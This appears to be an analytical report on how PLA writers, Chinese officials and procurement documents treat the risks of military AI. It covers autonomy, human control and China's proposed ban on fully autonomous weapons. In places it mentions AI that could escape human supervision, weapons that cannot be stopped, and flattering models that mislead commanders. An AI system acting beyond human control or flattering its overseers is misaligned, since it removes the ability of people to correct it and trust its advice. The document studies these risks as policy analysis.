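Lim comes closest to counting warnings by searching for articles that link AI to training data, data quality or data governance. The search found about 340 articles, with the annual count rising from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and 71 in the first half of 2026. None connected the data problem to officers who falsify reports because they fear the military purges. Lim can't tell whether PLA writers have overlooked this connection or cannot publish it. The same uncertainty applies to any danger that would embarrass the leadership, so a risk's absence from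 the newspaper is poor evidence that nobody in the PLA has thought of it.

### Enthusiasm in the same publications

Writers who worry about AI appear alongside others who expect it to win wars. Some of the writers Takagi discusses expect AI to develop in three stages: first improving commanders' decisions, then drafting whole operational plans, and finally dominating decisions on the battlefield. They think it could surpass most commanders, partly because it had outscored 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam. They also predict that AI will use tactics that defy human common sense and upgrade itself at high speed. They describe this as a new form of war that a first-class army should design before others do, although it sounds much like an AI that nobody could supervise.

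Takagi also records an argument for not worrying too much about AI's present faults. London in the early twentieth century had 300,000 horses and no good way of dealing with their manure, until cars replaced the horses. New forms of war may likewise make many present problems irrelevant. The analogy works for problems with the old technology, such as slow human planning, but more AI would tend to worsen the problems that come with AI, such as skewed data and unsupervised weapons.

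PLA Daily has been just as divided about humanoid robots. OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are leading the charge into ‘intelligent warfare’* describes an article on their combat advantages, whose author believed they could combine "tactical flexibility and strategic deterrence". TechSpot reports that in August 2026, a little over a year after the warning about indiscriminate killings, the newspaper called for faster development of humanoid combat robots.

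Sometimes both attitudes appear in one article. In *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang Long (2024) told readers of the navy's newspaper to reject both contempt for AI and the belief that it can do everything. Zhang wrote that people will still decide the outcome of wars, but expected weakly centralised or decentralised weapon systems to "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model".

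A more senior author has since recommended automation in a journal closer to doctrine. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in *China Military Science* in 2026 that the PLA should use algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. Bloomberg reported on the article in August, and the Ukrainian news site InternetUA carried a fuller version of the report. Zhu's proposal could cover anything from rerouting radio traffic to firing missiles, and the warnings would apply to only some of these decisions. In the same issue, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defense Technology recommended that people and machines make decisions together, with algorithms helping commanders process information and draw up plans.

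## Whether the warnings reach doctrine, policy and procurement

### The strategy textbook and the unpublished rules

The *Science of Military Strategy* is the closest text to PLA doctrine that outsiders can read. The National Defense University issued its latest known revision in August 2020, drafted by a team led by Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang. The postscript gives the shift from informatized to intelligentized warfare as one reason for the new edition. Wuthnow compared it with the 2017 version for *China Brief* and found that the chapter on war planning had gained a passage on the "rapid development of military intelligentization". He also found that most of the chapters on the individual services now listed intelligentization as a requirement for new capabilities, and that the navy's chapter called for progress on "intelligentized equipment".

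All of these additions promote AI. Wuthnow reports no new rule on what a machine may decide or when an officer must be able to stop it, though his comparison of the editions could have left out a passing remark. The additions about control that he describes concern people. A new section on wartime political work tells officers to unify the thinking of those who fight, keep Party organizations strong and control the news. It predicts that enemies will incite more defections in informatized and intelligentized wars, so the threat it identifies to control of the PLA is disloyal soldiers.

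In the short commentary *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, Mayer (2025) calls the 2020 edition a "decisive doctrinal turn", which overstates the change. The new passage still describes "informationized local wars" with some intelligentized features, and Wuthnow did not consider the book a fundamental rethinking of strategy. Mayer also argues that the book presents AI as a way to speed up centralized decisions, not as a reason to delegate them. If so, limits on autonomous weapons may have seemed largely unnecessary.

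The rules commanders must follow, from the strategic guidelines down to the operations regulations, remain secret. Teaching material on large operations is of little help because, as of 2021, the latest edition of the University's *Science of Campaigns* was fifteen years old.

The PLA's official 2011 dictionary defines an AI weapon as "a weapon that utilizes AI to pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets automatically", according to Kania's *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020). The definition includes systems that help with decisions but does not specify who makes those decisions. Kania found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met the definition.

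The US Defense Department has had a public directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012 and last revised it in 2023. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Some must also pass a senior review before development and another before use. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

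In 2020 Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent to the directive, and the PLA had released no policy on how it tests autonomous weapons. China does not appear to have published either since. A secret order could serve the same purpose inside the PLA, but other countries could not cite it if a Chinese weapon seemed to violate it.

Kania saw no clear evidence that the PLA was more inclined than other armed forces to remove people from decisions, a more cautious judgement than the one in her 2017 report. She expected it to keep humans in or on the loop in the near term, partly because the technology was not good enough to do without them. The Academy of Military Science had held a conference on the legal problems of military AI in September 2019, but the PLA still had no career path comparable to that of the American military's lawyers, who advise commanders during operations.

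The PLA has published nothing about drones or missile batteries as specific as China's guidelines for civilian AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. China's cyberspace regulator issued the guidelines in May 2026. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines also name "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

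### The weapons China would ban

China told a United Nations meeting in April 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It said such weapons have five characteristics, which Kania lists.

| Characteristic | What it means | A weapon that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon can kill | A reconnaissance drone |
| Autonomy | People take no part at any stage of the task | A drone whose operator approves each target |
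| Impossibility of termination | Nobody can stop it after launch | A drone with a working recall signal |
| Indiscriminate effect | It attacks regardless of conditions and targets | A missile that attacks only warships |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and exceeds human expectations | A weapon whose software stays fixed after testing |

The proposed ban covers only weapons that have all of these characteristics. A drone that searches an area, selects people and kills them without further orders would fall outside it if the crew could recall the drone by radio. Kania points out that no armed forces seem to want a weapon they cannot stop, and that an indiscriminate weapon would already violate the law of war. The ban would therefore restrict China very little.

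Two of the characteristics closely match the meanings of 失控 ("loss of control") that Li Qiang distinguished. A weapon that evolves beyond human expectations no longer does what people wanted, and people cannot step in to stop a weapon that is impossible to terminate. Chinese diplomacy thus reflects the fear of losing control, but only for weapons that are uncontrollable by design. A swarm with an off switch would remain legal even if it acted too fast for anyone to use the switch.

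In October 2019 the Chinese delegation called for a binding treaty to prevent "automated killing by machines". A month later the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, accused Chinese manufacturers of selling drones to the Middle East and advertising them as fully autonomous. Kania concluded that China was presenting itself as a supporter of a ban while continuing to develop a wide range of autonomous weapons. She noted that other major powers were just as reluctant to restrict themselves.

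China's December 2021 position paper on regulating military AI covered more than the narrow class of fully autonomous weapons. In it, China asked states to keep the relevant weapon systems under human control, to ensure that people could suspend them at any time, and not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. In a July 2022 working paper for the UN talks, China divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which have the five characteristics, and acceptable ones, which may be highly autonomous if people can control and suspend them. Neither paper sets a minimum time for a supervisor to react or a maximum number of weapons per supervisor, and neither binds the PLA.

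### What leaders and spokesmen have promised

The most specific promise concerns nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. The agreement does not cover conventional weapons, or the software that warns of an attack and advises the person who decides. Xi also gave up little by agreeing. Four years earlier, Kania had thought it "all but certain" that one human, Xi himself, would stay in the loop for nuclear decisions.

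The two governments have done little to build on the commitment. Breaking Defense (2025) published a proposal that they work out how to implement and verify it. China suggested in October 2025 that the two countries cooperate on AI, but CNAS (2026) noted that no talks had followed by early May 2026. Later that month the presidents met in Beijing and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

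China's Defence Ministry used the language of the warnings most directly on 11 March 2026. A reporter asked its spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, about the Pentagon's demand that American companies allow unrestricted military use of their AI, and about American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang replied that such conduct, including letting algorithms decide who lives or dies, could lead to 技术失控, which the ministry translated as "technological runaway". He added that the disaster in the film *The Terminator* could become real. He said China believed that people must remain in charge of military AI.

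In the English version of the answer, Jiang also says that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control", which repeats the 2021 position paper. The Chinese version has no such clause and says only that military uses of AI should be "led by people" (由人主导). The closest thing to a rule for weapons therefore appears only in the version for foreigners. A translator may have added a familiar diplomatic formula out of habit, but the difference makes the statement poor evidence of what the ministry tells Chinese soldiers.

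At a 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, China also declined to join a declaration that other countries had drafted. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the United States declined too. The Foreign Ministry's Li Chijiang explained China's idea of "human-centered" military AI at the summit.

Xi's emphasis depends on the audience. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI should "always remain under human control". On 30 July he told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that the PLA should make more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an intelligent military system. The official report, Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), mentions the Party's absolute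 leadership over the armed forces but not human control over machines. Xi did ask for rigorous testing under combat conditions, which could catch some of the design faults that PLA authors worry about. A short news report may omit much of what he said, but his call for more unmanned systems is an instruction from the chairman of the Central Military Commission, and none of his published instructions sets a limit on how far the PLA should go.

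### What the PLA asks companies to build

Procurement documents can show what the PLA is willing to pay for. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) describe those that deal with command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting in *China's Military AI Wish List*. They found the requests using keyword searches and a language model, then read a large subset.

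Many requests are for software that advises people. One system would predict how certain kinds of events will develop, and others would help commanders set objectives and allocate resources. Most of the targeting requests cover finding, locating and tracking a target, and a few cover assessing the damage afterwards. These steps come before and after the decision to fire, so a human could still make that decision.

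Other requests would put more strain on human supervision. One is for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. If a single officer spent 20 seconds checking each craft, checking 80 would take nearly 27 minutes. The PLA could assign more officers, but such a system is presumably meant to reduce the number needed. Another request is for technology to help missiles tell targets from background clutter, which would shift part of target recognition to the weapon.

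The sample contains no classified requests and none for major weapons, and the report on command and targeting mostly leaves robots and autonomous vehicles for later studies. Many of the projects are small and last only three to six months, so they may be experiments that never reach a unit. Probasco and colleagues also did not count requests by type, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. The requests therefore cannot show how autonomous the PLA's weapons are, or what share of its spending goes to keeping them under control.

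*China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), an article by the same researchers in *Foreign Affairs*, draws broader conclusions from three years of procurement requests. It describes drone swarms under development that would identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on them. The researchers worry most about software that uses public data to advise commanders. An enemy could flood social media with false signals to distort the software's advice. As with a flattering model, a human would still make the decision, but the false information might lead a commander to mistake a diplomatic gesture for preparations to attack.

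By August 2026 China had unveiled an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots choose which targets to attack first and with what, according to Semafor's *China's military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026). Pollpeter and Kerrigan had already written in 2021 that the PLA would adopt AI and autonomy while it was still debating how to use them.

### Software in place of distrusted commanders

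Bresnick and his co-authors also believe that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and may be tempted to use AI in place of a "weak, inexperienced officer corps". The requests are poor evidence of this motive, because a request normally specifies what a product must do, not why the buyer wants it. American, Israeli and Ukrainian forces use similar software, so an army with too much information to read may want it for that reason alone.

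The purges make the distrust easier to believe. On 24 January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. Lim calls them the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. By August only two of the Commission's seven members remained, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, a career discipline inspector. Lim cites an estimate that permanent appointees held barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts.

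Lim sees the purges and the investment in AI as two answers to the same problem, since Xi wants to control an army whose competence he doubts. The timing only partly supports this. The PLA published the requests in the CSET report before it lost Zhang and Liu, so it cannot have written them to replace those two men. But Xi had already begun removing senior officers in 2023, and concern about inexperienced commanders goes back further.

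Software would also be a poor substitute for the officers whom Xi has removed. A program that assesses whether a brigade is ready for war depends on what the brigade reports. In disciplinary rules issued at the end of 2025, the Commission warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that units lie. If officers lie more because they fear a purge, the software will repeat their lies and make them look objective. Lim notes that programs fed by sensors are much less exposed to this problem. Sonar that detects submarines, for example, does not rely on officers' reports, but it cannot do the work of a chief of staff.

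### Why Chinese officers publish the warnings

Professional concern best explains the technical articles. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which officers, defence engineers and academics discuss obstacles to military AI. People who want a weapon to work have good reason to describe its faults, and Xi's demand for rigorous testing suggests the leadership shares the concern. This explanation works less well for authors who insist that a human must make the decision, no matter how good the machine becomes.

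Officers have an obvious interest in that claim, because it protects their jobs. In the PLA Daily articles that Lim searched, authors defended the commander's role in operational terms, such as the battlefield and the chain of command, well over 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. The newspaper was already printing such arguments in 2018, so they did not begin as a protest against the recent purges, though officers may have more reason to make them now. PLA Daily is the Commission's own newspaper, so it would be unlikely to keep printing them if the leadership objected.

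The Party has its own reasons to want a human in charge. It can promote a loyal commander and arrest a disloyal one, but it cannot reward or punish software. In 2020 Kania repeated her earlier point that leaders wary of delegating to officers may be even warier of delegating to machines. The textbook's new section on political work and Xi's stress on absolute leadership both fit this view. Party language is rare in Lim's articles, but this is only weak evidence against it. As Lim points out, a professional argument can serve a political purpose, and PLA authors do not treat the commander's authority as separate from the Party's.

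The ministry's statement of March 2026, which warned foreigners that American AI might escape control, was most likely meant to criticize the United States, since it answered a question about American conduct. PLA Daily drew a different lesson from the same war in Iran, telling Chinese soldiers that they needed to catch up with American AI. According to the South China Morning Post, the newspaper treated the use of AI there as proof of its "significant strategic value" and called its rapid adoption for combat "inevitable" and necessary for the PLA. But rivalry with the United States cannot explain the articles on skewed data and flattering models, because those describe faults in software that the PLA's own commanders would use.
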